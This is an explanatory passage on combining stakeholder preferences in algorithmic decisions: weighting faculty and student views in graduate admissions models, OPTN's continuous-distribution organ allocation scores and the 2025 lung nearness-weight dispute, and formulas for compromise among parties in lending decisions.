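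|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of college | 4 of 9 | 6 of 7 | 63%, in | 65%, in | 73%, in |
| Holds a master's degree | 1 of 9 | 6 of 7 | 44%, out | 48%, out | 63%, in |
| Arts awards | 7 of 9 | 3 of 7 | 63%, in | 60%, in | 53%, in |
| Gender | 1 of 9 | 4 of 7 | 31%, out | 34%, out | 43%, out |
| Ethnicity | 4 of 9 | 5 of 7 | 56%, in | 58%, in | 63%, in |

The master's degree is the only feature whose inclusion depends on the weighting scheme. It enters the model once the faculty hold more than about 52% of the vote. But with so few people, a single student could matter as much as the scheme. If one more student had included the master's degree, it would also have passed under equal group weighting.

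### Which mistake is worse

Faculty and students disagreed more sharply about errors. Nearly all the students preferred a model that wrongly admits people to one that wrongly rejects them. One spoke of "erring on the side of giving people a chance". Another thought that admitting an unqualified person would harm nobody else and might help that person.

Zhang and colleagues report that faculty, unlike students, worried more about admitting applicants who would fail than about rejecting applicants who would succeed. One said, "It's more detrimental to bring a student who cannot succeed," because the university would be at fault. But the researchers don't say how many faculty held this view, and the faculty views they quote are mixed. Another faculty member was more concerned that committees lacked the time and people to review applications properly.

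The researchers suggest that students remember being applicants more vividly, whereas faculty think about the consequences for the institution. What each group sees may also matter, since faculty meet the admitted students who struggle but never the rejected applicants who would have done well.

The models learned from past decisions, so admitting an applicant counted as an error if the committee had rejected them, even though the committee could have been mistaken. One student said that such admissions might correct for bias in the old decisions, which is a reason to want more of them even without wanting to admit people who will fail. The faculty member who feared admitting someone who could not succeed meant a different kind of mistake. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about how far to trust past committees.

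The researchers could not use their data to settle this because they could not tell who had succeeded. The school did not keep records of graduates' jobs or track rejected applicants, and most graduates had high grades.

*GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes a program that predicted which PhD applicants the computer science committee at the University of Texas at Austin would admit. Reviewers used its scores to check apparently clear cases quickly and spend more time on borderline ones, which cut total reviewing time by at least 74%. Faculty supplied the program's list of "elite" and "good" universities. An applicant whom earlier committees would have wrongly rejected was likely to get a low score and a quick check.

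The department stopped using the program in 2020. Inside Higher Ed reported that graduate students had attacked it on Twitter, and that a physics professor at another university had complained that it built in whatever bias the committee had in 2013. The university said that a faculty member had looked at every application and that the department dropped the program because it was hard to maintain.

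Zhang and colleagues could recruit only enrolled students, so the study lacks the views on errors of applicants the committee had rejected, people who had gone elsewhere and people still planning to apply. Rejected applicants might have been even more concerned about wrong rejections. Enrolled students also have interests that applicants don't yet have, because they will share classes and group projects with whoever gets in.

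### Combining the two views of error

Zhang and colleagues leave open how much weight to give each group. They suggest joint discussions or a weighted vote like the one in Pittsburgh, and say representatives of the groups should help choose the method. They add that the question is harder because today's students may later become decision makers.

A calculation shows what merging would involve. The study did not ask anyone to put a cost on each error, so the costs here are invented. Let *p* be an applicant's chance of succeeding on the course, *a* the cost of a wrong admission and *b* the cost of a wrong rejection. Admitting the applicant has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*a*, and rejecting them has an expected cost of *pb*. Admission is the better choice when

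$$p > \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose the faculty consider a wrong admission three times as bad as a wrong rejection, so their cut-off is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If the students consider a wrong rejection twice as bad as a wrong admission, their cut-off is 1/(1 + 2) = 0.33. Averaging the cut-offs with different weights gives the following results for three applicants whose chances of success are 40%, 60% and 80%.

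| Whose view counts | Cut-off | Applicants admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 0.33 | 40%, 60%, 80% |
| Head-count weighting (nine students, seven faculty) | 0.52 | 60%, 80% |
| Equal group weighting | 0.54 | 60%, 80% |
| 70% faculty, 30% students | 0.625 | 80% |
| Faculty only | 0.75 | 80% |

For these three applicants, giving the faculty 70% of the weight has the same result as ignoring the students. The applicant with a 60% chance is admitted when the two groups have equal weight but rejected at 70/30.

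As in the loan example, averaging the costs instead of the cut-offs changes the result. The combined cut-off becomes 0.57 with equal weights and 0.65 with the 70/30 split. The two methods give the same cut-off if each group's costs are first rescaled to add up to 1.

Rescaling doesn't stop people from exaggerating. If the faculty said that a wrong admission was nine times as bad as a wrong rejection, their cut-off would be 0.9 and the equally weighted average would rise to 0.62. That would help them almost as much as an official 70% share. Taking the median of everyone's cut-offs would make exaggeration pointless, but with nine students and seven faculty, the median is the students' 0.33.

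The formula is also hard to apply in practice because it requires each applicant's chance of success, while the models in the study estimated the chance that a past committee would admit the applicant. To use the formula, a school would have to follow its students' progress for years, and it would still know little about the applicants it had rejected.

### When the number of places is fixed

The calculation so far assumes that schools can admit everyone above the cut-off, but often they can't. The University of Washington Graduate School's *Policy 3.1*, for example, limits each programme to the number of students its staff and facilities can teach well. If a programme has 60 places and intends to fill them all, it admits the top 60 applicants, and the sixtieth applicant's chance of success becomes the cut-off, regardless of which errors faculty and students want to avoid.

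The two kinds of error then rise and fall together. Suppose 100 of the applicants would succeed, and 45 of those admitted are among them. The school has made 15 wrong admissions and 55 wrong rejections. If it ranks applicants a little better and admits 46 who would succeed, it makes 14 wrong admissions and 54 wrong rejections. In general, with *K* places, *N* applicants who would succeed and *T* of them admitted, the total cost is

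$$a(K - T) + b(N - T)$$

Whatever the values of *a* and *b*, the cost is lowest when *T* is as large as possible. Faculty and students should therefore both want to admit the applicants most likely to succeed. The student who thought that admitting an unqualified person harms nobody else was wrong in this case, because another applicant loses the place.

The disagreement about errors can still affect the number of places. Faculty with a cut-off of 0.75 might prefer to leave some places empty, and students might press the university to pay for more. Once everyone accepts the number, the dispute is about how to rank applicants. People can disagree about what success means, which facts predict it, and whether some wrong rejections are worse than others, for instance when the applicant has had fewer opportunities.

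Another invented example shows how the weights matter. Two applicants compete for the last place. Ana went to a top-ranked college and has two years of work experience, so she scores 1 for college and 0.2 for work. Ben went to a low-ranked college and has eight years of work experience, so he scores 0.25 and 0.8. The faculty weight college at 60% and work at 40%, while the students weight college at 20% and work at 80%.

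| Weighting | Ana | Ben | Gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty only | 0.68 | 0.47 | Ana |
| Students only | 0.36 | 0.69 | Ben |
| Equal group weighting | 0.52 | 0.58 | Ben |
| 70% faculty, 30% students | 0.58 | 0.54 | Ana |

This example has no cut-off, but the choice between equal and unequal weights still determines who is admitted. The example may also show more realistically what faculty and students would have to negotiate. Everyone in the study wanted to use work experience, but six of the seven faculty members wanted to use the college's ranking, compared with four of the nine students.

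### Admissions software in 2025 and 2026

Universities have since begun to use AI in graduate admissions, and they differ on how much it should do. The Council of Graduate Schools' *Building the AI-Ready Graduate School* (2026) describes commercial tools that process transcripts, answer applicants' questions and do a first review of essays. It also describes a tool that Georgia Tech piloted in early 2025 to predict applicants' success and identify qualities such as leadership. Georgia Tech says its researchers have been developing such predictive tools with its online master's programme in analytics since 2021. The Council advises universities to keep human judgement in admissions decisions and monitor the results for bias.

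The University of Washington would not allow its own programmes to use a tool like that, because its Graduate School bars AI from judging an applicant's potential and from directly ranking, selecting or eliminating candidates. The school's *Guidance on the Use of AI for Graduate Admissions Committees* (2026) permits more clerical uses, such as summarising transcripts, flagging missing documents and pointing out inconsistencies in reviewers' ratings, but a person must check every summary and flag. At the University of Michigan, the Rackham Graduate School's *Responsibilities of Rackham Graduate Admissions Committees* is less specific. It recommends caution with generative AI because the technology's effects on the evaluation of applications are largely untested.

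The line between clerical help and judgement is not always clear. A summary of an application can leave out the detail that would have persuaded a reader, according to the Washington guidance. A tool that highlights every applicant below a certain grade average does not eliminate anyone, but a tired reviewer may treat the highlight as a reason to stop reading.

Admissions staff share some of the participants' doubts. *The Algorithm at the Gate* (Gooch and Haviland, 2026) reports on a February 2025 survey of a professional association for graduate admissions. Respondents rated uses of AI from 1 (clearly unethical) to 4 (clearly ethical). Letting AI judge applications with no further human evaluation scored 1.54, the lowest of any use by a university. A first evaluation by AI, followed by a human one, scored 2.89, just short of "likely ethical". About 73% expected AI to make evaluating candidates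 easier over the next two to four years, but 71% disagreed that it would make admissions fairer.

Respondents volunteered, and at most 206 of the association's 1,207 members completed any part of the survey. Tools and opinions may also have changed since. Still, the low score for full automation fits the view of all 16 participants in the earlier study. The survey did not include applicants, so it cannot show whether they would accept a first evaluation by AI as readily as the staff did.

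The law also limits what either group could put into a model. In *Compliance in application review and in application prompts* (2025), the UW Graduate School tells reviewers not to consider race, sex or other protected characteristics, directly or indirectly. They may consider an applicant's experiences, including how the applicant dealt with obstacles. In the vote worked out above, ethnicity passed under all three schemes, but a committee at Washington could not have acted on it. If faculty and students both want a diverse class, they must pursue it by other means. Several participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues suggested recruiting more widely and offering mentoring or funding.

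Applicants have little say. Washington requires programmes to state on the application page how they use AI, and committees must review their tools for bias every year. Each committee must include at least three members of the graduate faculty, but need not include a student or an applicant. Applicants who dislike a tool can complain publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that applicants, parents and students at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill objected after the student newspaper revealed that the university was using AI to assess the grammar and style of essays in undergraduate admissions.

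The Council of Graduate Schools goes a little further and recommends that universities put graduate students on their AI committees. Like the students in the experiment, these would be people who had already been admitted. Including rejected applicants would be harder because most have no further connection with the university, but the university could write to them after the admissions season and ask for their views. At Washington, committees keep yearly logs of their AI use in case of appeals. These logs may help a rejected applicant challenge a decision, but they don't give applicants a say in the rules for later decisions.

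## Donor organs in the United States: from community survey to score

People waiting for a donated organ in the United States sometimes get a say in the rules that rank them, which applicants to graduate school rarely do. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules for sharing organs from dead donors, and it normally asks for public comment before it changes them. In 2022 it also ran a survey in which anyone could say how it should rank patients who need a kidney.

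The decision makers are OPTN's Board of Directors and its committees for each organ, whose members include transplant doctors and some patients. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal agency, oversees OPTN. Organ procurement organisations recover organs from donors and offer each one to patients' hospitals, following a ranked list of patients. The decision subjects are the patients on the list.

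### One score for each patient

OPTN used to sort patients into classes. A patient inside a circle around the donor's hospital might come before anyone outside it, so a very sick patient a mile beyond the line could lose an organ to a healthier one a mile within it. Under *continuous distribution*, which OPTN introduced for lungs in 2023, each patient gets a single score instead:

$$S = \sum_{k} w_k r_k$$

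Here *r* is the patient's rating on attribute *k*, from 0 to 1, and *w* is the attribute's weight. The weights add up to 100. A patient who is slightly further away loses only a few points, which greater urgency can offset.

The ratings and the weights require different kinds of judgement. A rating scale can score a patient's blood type by the share of donors whose organs the patient could accept, which is mainly a matter of evidence. The weight determines how much having a hard-to-match blood type counts relative to another patient's urgency, and no medical fact settles this. For kidneys, OPTN's committee built the rating scales from clinical data and used the survey to help set the weights.

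### Turning comparisons into weights

The survey used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compared attributes two at a time and said which mattered more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). They stated the ratio between two attributes directly, whereas participants in Pittsburgh chose between whole cases and a program inferred the weights behind their choices.

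Suppose a participant compares three attributes. She says that urgency is 3 times as important as waiting time and 5 times as important as being near the donor, and that waiting time is 3 times as important as being near the donor. Her answers go into a matrix in which each row shows how one attribute compares with the others. The entries below the diagonal are the reciprocals of those above it.

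| | Urgency | Waiting time | Nearness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.64 |
| Waiting time | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 0.26 |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.10 |

A simple way to get the weights is to take the geometric mean of each row, which for three entries is the cube root of their product. The urgency row gives the cube root of 15, or 2.47. The other two rows give 1 and 0.41. Dividing each figure by their total, 3.87, produces the weights in the last column. Saaty's own method looks for the weights *w* that satisfy

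$$Aw = \lambda_{\max} w$$

where *A* is the matrix and λ is its largest eigenvalue. With three attributes the two methods always give the same weights, but with more they can differ slightly.

The participant's answers don't quite fit together. If urgency is 3 times as important as waiting time, and waiting time is 3 times as important as nearness, urgency should be 9 times as important as nearness, but she said 5. The eigenvalue measures this kind of mismatch. It equals the number of attributes, *n*, when the answers fit perfectly, and it grows as they conflict. Saaty turned it into a consistency index:

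$$CI = \frac{\lambda_{\max} - n}{n - 1}$$

In the example the eigenvalue is 3.04, so the index is 0.02. An analyst then divides the index by the average index for random matrices of the same size, which is about 0.58 for three attributes. The result, the consistency ratio, is 0.03. By convention a ratio below 0.1 is good enough, and a participant with a higher one should reconsider their answers.

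The check matters because contradictory answers can produce sensible-looking weights. A person might prefer urgency to waiting time, waiting time to nearness, and nearness to urgency, each by a factor of 3. The method would give each attribute a weight of one third, as it would for someone who finds all three equally important. Only the consistency ratio distinguishes the two people, at 1.15 for the first and 0 for the second.

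The scale itself can also cause inconsistency. A participant who considers urgency 5 times as important as waiting time, and waiting time 5 times as important as nearness, would have to rate urgency 25 times as important as nearness to be consistent, but the scale stops at 9.

Analysts usually combine several people's answers by taking the geometric mean of each entry. If one person answers 3 and another answers 1/3, the geometric mean is 1, which treats the two attributes as equal. The ordinary average would be 1.67 whichever attribute came first, so each would appear more important than the other.

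### Who answered the kidney survey

The survey was open from 27 January to 23 March 2022, and 431 people took part. Larkin (2022) reported the results to OPTN's kidney committee in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*. The survey covered eight attributes, which make 28 pairs. It described most of the attributes as patients, such as "a medically urgent (no dialysis access) candidate" or someone who had waited 10 to 15 years.

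Medical urgency ranked first, and nearness to the donor ranked last, losing all seven of its comparisons. Participants favored patients who are biologically hard to match over children, and children over people who had waited a long time. They were split between children and people who had donated an organ in the past.

Larkin presented the overall weights in three ways. The first counted every participant equally, which Larkin warned would skew the result towards hospital professionals. The second gave six groups equal weight. The third showed only the ratings of the kidney committee, the body that would use the results to draft a policy. The table shows each group's influence under the first two methods.

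| Group | Share of participants | Share with equal groups | Influence per person with equal groups (hospital professional = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transplant hospital professionals | 65% | 16.7% | 1 |
| Other transplant, medical or research professionals | 11% | 16.7% | 5.9 |
| Patients | 10% | 16.7% | 6.5 |
| Organ procurement professionals | 8% | 16.7% | 8.1 |
| Tissue-typing laboratory professionals | 6% | 16.7% | 10.8 |
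| General public and others | 1% | 16.7% | 65 |

A member of the public therefore counts about 65 times as much as a hospital professional, although the ratio could be anywhere from about 46 to 94 because 1% of 431 could be three to six people. If the survey combined answers with geometric means, one member of the public who changed an answer from 1 to 9 would raise the combined ratio for that pair by roughly 10%, while a hospital professional who made the same change would raise it by about 0.1%. A sixth of the result would depend on a handful of people who happened to find the survey and may not resemble the public.

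Larkin's label for the second set of figures, "population-adjusted", is misleading because no population has equal numbers of surgeons, laboratory staff and members of the public. Equal weighting also helps patients less than it seems to, because four of the six groups are professionals. The professionals' combined share falls from 90% to 67%, while the patients' share rises from 10% to 17%. If OPTN had treated the professionals as one group, patients would have had a third of the influence.

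The "patients" made up a tenth of the participants, and most of them had already received a transplant or were relatives of someone who had. Only a minority were still waiting for a kidney, though they had the most at stake. The admissions study had a similar gap, since its students had all been admitted. Some participants belonged to two groups, such as hospital staff who had received transplants.

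The committee's own ratings raise no question of how to weight different groups. But they may have mattered most, since the committee was free to decide what to do with the other two sets of ratings. Larkin reminded members that the exercise was not a public opinion survey and that they should read the comments alongside the numbers.

### What the comparisons left out

In the comments, several participants said they would give nearness more weight for kidneys that were likely to fail sooner, because such kidneys deteriorate more on a long journey, and would ignore distance for a good kidney that could travel. A score with one fixed weight for nearness can't account for this difference between kidneys. Other participants rejected the trade-off and wanted OPTN to improve its transport so that distance would matter less.

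Some participants added their own conditions or assumptions to the questions. One would choose the nearby patient if that patient was in worse health, although the comparison was meant to test only distance. Another assumed that the child in the example was now over 18. A few days into the survey, OPTN revised the description of the nearby patient to make clear that the other patient was a very long flight away, so the earliest participants had answered a slightly different question.

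Larkin's account of the results does not mention checking whether each participant's 28 answers were consistent with one another. Larkin advises the committee to look at whether participants preferred the same attribute, and equally strongly, but those tests only compare participants with each other. Seven well-chosen comparisons were enough to fix a participant's eight weights, so the other 21 would have given plenty of evidence about that participant's consistency.

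### From stated weights to simulated results

OPTN planned to use the survey to decide which policies to simulate, and then to draft a proposal. As simulation became more powerful, committees began using it to choose the weights. *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design* (Weimer, 2025) traces this change in the work on lungs, kidneys, pancreases and livers. In Weimer's account, the weights came to serve less as a statement of values than as settings that a machine-learning program could adjust to get a good mix of efficiency and fairness. OPTN (2025) records that the lung committee still had "policy optimization" by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on its agenda in August 2025.

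An exercise of this kind starts with records of real donors and patients. A program replays them under a trial set of weights and calculates who would have received an organ, how far organs would have travelled and how many people would have died waiting. Analysts repeat this for many sets of weights. They can then train a machine-learning model on these runs to predict the results of weights they haven't simulated. A search program then looks for weights that meet the committee's aims, such as keeping deaths at or below the present level and, within that limit, shortening journeys as much as possible.

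Simulation has an advantage over the survey because few people can predict what a given weight will do. The lung committee later compared three options that gave nearness 10%, 15% and 18% of the score. All three shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles, because they also differed in how quickly a patient's points fell with distance. So a survey respondent who gives nearness 10% has said very little about how far organs should travel.

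But the survey's participants lose influence in the process. An optimiser needs judgements such as how many longer journeys would be worth one fewer death, and someone who called urgency three times as important as waiting time has not made that judgement. Whoever chooses the outcomes and sets the limits now makes it instead. OPTN could also survey patients about outcomes, describing the likely results of several policies and asking participants to rank them. The 2022 survey did not do this, and it has not yet led to a kidney score in use. By November 2025 OPTN had paused its work on continuous distribution for other organs.

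Simulations can also be wrong. According to Neeraj Sinha, who works at an OPTN member institution but commented in a personal capacity, transplant rates for lung patients with blood type O fell unexpectedly soon after the new score began in March 2023. People with type O can accept organs only from type O donors. The old rules had favoured patients with the same blood type as the donor, and Sinha told OPTN that the modelling had underestimated the effect of removing this priority. OPTN gave type O patients more points that September, and their transplant rate improved.

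### Why the lung score came under pressure

The lung score otherwise seems to have helped many of the people it was meant to help. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a February 2026 review, found that access appeared to have improved for women, short patients and some patients with antibodies against many donors. It also reported longer journeys and a rise in *allocation out of sequence*, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the list.

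Continuous distribution may have contributed to this rise. It spread the top of each list over more hospitals, and a procurement organisation has to contact all of them. OPTN's (2025) summary of the lung committee's meeting on 30 October reports that the median number of transplant programmes among the first 25 places on a list rose from about 8 to 15. A member from a procurement organisation said that reaching the twentieth place could take more than 11 hours. Staff who are short of time may skip down the list to a hospital they expect to accept the organ.

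The committee doubted this explanation because most out-of-sequence offers happened near the top of the list, before staff had called many hospitals. Members pointed to other causes, such as hospitals that accept a lung and then turn it down just before surgery. A few procurement organisations accounted for most of the cases.

The Board had asked the committee on 16 October to consider changes to the points for nearness. Analysts simulated weights from 0 to 100% and found that a higher weight would shorten journeys but probably increase deaths on the waiting list and make access worse for patients with type O blood. The committee opposed any change it expected to increase those deaths. It preferred to bring in efficiency measures the Board had already approved, such as filters for offers a hospital would never accept, and to deal directly with the organisations that skipped patients most.

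### Two votes in four days

At a Board meeting on 7 November, the committee's chair warned that a higher weight for nearness could lead to more deaths. After the meeting, the Board asked for a proposal by 20 November (OPTN, 2025, summary of the 13 November meeting). The committee had one week left when it met on 13 November, and it met again on 17 November to consider three options (OPTN, 2025, summary of the 17 November meeting).

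| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for nearness | 18% | 15% | 10% (as before) |
| Points for nearness | Fall to 50% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | Fall to 25% between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles | Full for the first 100 nautical miles, then fall to 25% between 400 and 1,000 |
| Median programmes in the first 25 places (16 before) | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| Median journey | About 100 nautical miles shorter | About 100 nautical miles shorter | About 100 nautical miles shorter |
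| Deaths on the waiting list | Stable | Slight rise, within the margin of error | Begin to rise |

Transplant rates for type O patients hardly changed under any option. All three options slightly reduced the rate for children, with option 2 reducing it the least. They may also have slightly reduced the rate for the shortest patients, who already get fewer transplants. A representative of the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses OPTN's data, noted that this mainly affects women, and that the disadvantages of being short and having type O blood compound each other.

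The committee voted for a fourth option, which was to leave the score alone and monitor the trend. OPTN lists 16 members as present and records 12 votes, all for no change. The vice chair then asked members which of the other three they would choose if the Board insisted on acting. Nine chose option 2 and three abstained.

This second vote gave the Board an option it could adopt. Members had to rank the options without their favourite, and the result showed which change they disliked least. A committee that refuses to name a fallback risks getting a worse policy, but naming one makes the change look more acceptable than its members think it is. The three who abstained avoided giving that impression, but they had no influence over which option came next.

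On 20 November the Board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight for nearness to 15% by emergency action. OPTN (2025) acknowledges in its summary of the meeting that the committee had unanimously expressed discomfort with changing the system at that time.

### The Board's reasons

The Board wanted procurement organisations to follow the list. HRSA had found that the rise in out-of-sequence offers coincided with continuous distribution. Its representatives told the committee that compliance had fallen furthest in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new system had changed most. They said about 90% of patients on the waiting list had been affected and one organ in five had gone out of sequence in the previous year. They also warned that the violations exposed OPTN to lawsuits, which diverted money from patients.

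A fair score is of limited use to these patients if the people who offer the organs don't follow it. This is easy to overlook because a patient whom staff skip at two in the morning may never find out, and so has little reason to write to the Board.

Out-of-sequence offers had already fallen by November, nearly to their level before continuous distribution, and the committee took this as a reason to wait. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once people stopped watching, and hoped to restart work on scores for other organs. HRSA's representatives considered the predicted effect on deaths small and partly speculative because the simulations used data from 2024. That year, about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence, and the real system did not follow the model's rules.

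The argument for acting quickly was still weak. A drop from 16 programmes to 14 would undo only about a quarter of the increase since 2023, and nobody had shown that it would make staff skip fewer patients. The Registry's representative thought the change could even make matters worse, because hospitals whose patients had lost access would look for other ways to get them organs. If the simulations were too unreliable to show that more patients would die, they couldn't show that the change was safe either.

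HRSA's role makes it harder to say who decided. In October, one of its representatives told the committee that the agency would not dictate which policy to make. But in an Executive Committee summary in February, OPTN (2026) described the emergency change as a response to HRSA.

### What the new weights do to a patient's rank

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after the change.

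| Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival for one year without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival for five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood type, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being a child, or having donated an organ | 25 | 23.6 |
| Nearness to the donor | 10 | 15 |

The five extra points came from all the other attributes in proportion to their weights, so each of those weights was multiplied by 85/90. Blood type, antibodies and height each went from 5 points to about 4.7.

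The simulations predicted effects on groups of patients, but the formula also shows how two individuals can change places in the ranking. Suppose a nearby patient gets all the points for nearness and a distant one gets a quarter of them. Under the old weights, the nearby patient has 30 points from the other attributes, and the distant patient, who is sicker, has 40.

| | Nearby patient | Distant patient | Ranks first |
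|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 30 + 10 = 40 | 40 + 2.5 = 42.5 | Distant patient |
| New weights | 28.3 + 15 = 43.3 | 37.8 + 3.75 = 41.5 | Nearby patient |

The distant patient used to need a lead of 7.5 points on everything else to rank first, and now needs 11.9 points, measured on the old scale. OPTN also replaced the two old rating scales for distance with a single new one, so the real effect depends on the exact distances.

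Two patients at the same hospital, such as one with type O blood and one with type A, keep their order because the other weights all shrink in the same proportion. Patients are harmed when they compete with others nearer the donor, and the harm is greatest for those who can accept few lungs and therefore need offers from far away. Losing 0.3 of a point for blood type hurts them much less than the extra points nearer patients receive for being close.

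No simulation seems to have covered the patients for whom this matters most, those with antibodies against many donors. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-typing laboratory, told OPTN in July 2026 that he could find no modelling for them. Donna Appell of the Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network explained that the syndrome causes severe bleeding, so patients need platelet transfusions, which can give them antibodies that rule out many donors. Some also develop lung disease that only a transplant can treat.

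### Comments after the fact

The Board's resolution allowed public comment to begin up to six months after the change took effect. The new score took effect in May 2026, according to HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes* gave the expected date as 7 May. OPTN opened the comment period on 20 May and closed it on 3 July.

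Patient groups had objected well before that. In a letter of 24 February, Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other organisations asked why the Board had overruled its experts and when the public would be able to comment. They argued that the problem of out-of-sequence offers had largely resolved itself and that the new weights would increase deaths among the patients who are hardest to match. They wrote again through OPTN's formal channel in April.

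Sinha also objected that the Board had justified skipping prior comment by calling the matter an emergency, but then took almost six months to put the change into effect. That was long enough for the 44-day comment period that OPTN eventually held. The delay may have had practical causes, such as reprogramming the system, but OPTN could have collected comments during that work.

Haytham Elgharably and Satish Chandrashekaran, the surgical and medical directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital, worried about older patients with scarred lungs. Their disease can worsen quickly, but they already lose points because they are likely to live for fewer years after a transplant. The two directors also pointed out that hospitals unwilling to travel can already decline distant offers, so the score need not discourage hospitals that are willing.

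The opponents agreed that the Board was wrong but wanted different scores. Most asked for the old weights back. Sinha also preferred the old weights, but proposed that if nearness kept its 15%, all five points should come from children's priority, which would fall from 20 to 15. Sinha thought a child would still outrank any adult. The Children's Organ Transplant Association, which had signed the patient groups' letter, might not have supported this proposal.

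LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, took a more moderate position in a comment signed by its executive director, Darren Lahrman, who is also a member of the Board. It told OPTN that it respected the Board's authority to decide, but that when the Board departs from an expert committee's advice, it should explain why and say how it will watch for harm. This seems a reasonable minimum. The Board can't be bound by the committee's advice, because it has to consider matters outside the committee's expertise, such as legal risk and the effect on other organs. But it published little about how it weighed those matters against the predicted harm to patients.

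The comments are a poor measure of how many people held each view. The Foundation offered a letter that supporters could send in a minute, and many comments repeat its paragraphs word for word. The Lung Transplant Foundation set a goal of more than 500 submissions. Like the kidney survey, the comment period attracted people already connected with transplants, but OPTN had no weights to apply to the comments and no rule for how many objections would change its decision. The comments were more useful as a source of reasons, such as the gap in the modelling that Pattanayak found.

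Professionals and patients are not always on opposite sides. The kidney survey treated them as separate groups whose views might need balancing. In the lung dispute, however, the committee's doctors and the patients' organisations wanted the same thing, while the Board and a federal agency wanted something else. Changing the balance between doctors and patients would have made little difference to the outcome, because neither group had the final vote.

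It will be hard to tell whether the new weights have worked. Out-of-sequence offers were falling before the change, so a further fall would not prove the weights caused it. Deaths on the waiting list are rare enough that a real increase could take a long time to detect, and patients who wait longer may survive to their transplant in worse condition. At a Board meeting on 5 June, a member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence offers for each organ, partly to judge the effect of the lung change. HRSA was still developing them (OPTN, 2026).

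It is unclear whether the Board has reached a final decision since the comments closed. Under the November resolution, the emergency change expires in May 2027, twelve months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

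## Calculating a compromise from each party's preferences

In *Beyond Predictions*, Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei (2025) propose a way to combine views without a vote. Their program estimates how much each possible action is worth to each party, as a number from 0 to 1, and a formula then picks a compromise. They call this number a reward, while economists usually call it a payoff or utility.

### From predictions to payoffs

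A lender, for example, can offer a full loan, offer a smaller loan or refuse. The framework starts with records of past applicants, the lender's actions and the outcomes. It then adds each party's payoff for each combination of action and outcome, such as a full loan that the borrower repays in part. A program uses the records to train a model that predicts the outcome of each action for a new applicant. It also trains a model of each party's payoffs, because nobody can state a payoff for every possible case.

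The program can then work out party *i*'s expected payoff from action *a* for an applicant with characteristics *x*:

$$u_i(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x, a)\; q_i(x, a, o)$$

Here *P* is the predicted chance of outcome *o*, and *q* is the party's payoff if *o* happens. Suppose full repayment is worth 1 to the lender, partial repayment 0.5 and no repayment 0. If a risky applicant given a full loan has a 30% chance of repaying all of it and a 20% chance of repaying part of it, the full loan is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.4 to the lender.

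Vineis and colleagues' program chooses a compromise formula by testing several on past cases. It measures the results on criteria that the user chooses, such as profit or equal approval rates for different groups. For each criterion, it rescales the results so that the best formula gets 1 and the worst gets 0. It then adds up each formula's scores, weighted as the user specifies, and keeps the formula with the highest total.

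This step gives a lot of power to the user, which in banking would be the bank. The rescaling also makes the choice depend on which formulas are on the list. Suppose profit has 60% of the weight and equality 40%. Formula F earns a profit of 10 and scores 70 for equality, while G earns 8 and scores 80. With only these two on the list, F wins by 0.6 to 0.4. Adding formula H, which earns nothing and scores 80 for equality, changes the winner to G. G's profit of 8 now counts as 0.8 instead of 0, which raises its total to 0.88, even though H is no better than G on either measure.

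### Three formulas and one loan

The simplest formula is the *weighted sum*, which multiplies each party's payoff by its weight and adds the results. The *Nash product*, named after the mathematician John Nash, multiplies the parties' payoffs together. *Maximin* looks only at the party with the lowest payoff and picks the action that makes this payoff as high as possible. For an action *a*, the three scores are

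$$\sum_i w_i u_i(a), \qquad \prod_i u_i(a), \qquad \min_i u_i(a)$$

The table applies them to one invented application. In the 80/20 sum, the lender has 80% of the weight.

| Action | Lender's payoff | Applicant's payoff | Equal sum | 80/20 sum | Nash product | Lowest payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full loan | 0.4 | 1.0 | **1.4** | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Smaller loan | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.62 | **0.42** | **0.6** |
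| Refusal | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | **0.72** | 0 | 0 |

The equal sum picks the full loan because the applicant gains 0.3 over the smaller loan and the lender loses only 0.2. The product picks the smaller loan because it responds to proportional changes. Moving from the smaller loan to the full one raises the applicant's payoff by 43% but cuts the lender's by a third, which lowers the product slightly. Maximin also picks the smaller loan. A weighted sum would pick it only if the lender had between 60% and 70% of the weight.

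The product and maximin formulas share a serious fault here. Because the applicant values refusal at 0, both give it a score of 0, however much the lender wants it. Both would therefore select a loan to someone almost certain to default, even if the lender valued that loan at only 0.01.

Nash's theory of bargaining addresses this by subtracting what each party would get without an agreement before multiplying. If the lender and applicant can't agree, the lender refuses the loan and gets 0.9, while the applicant gets 0. Both loans give the lender less than 0.9, so the lender refuses. The smaller loan comes out best in the table only because the plain product leaves out the lender's right to refuse. Whether to leave it out depends on whether the lender is free to refuse or owes applicants some access to credit, which the formula can't determine.

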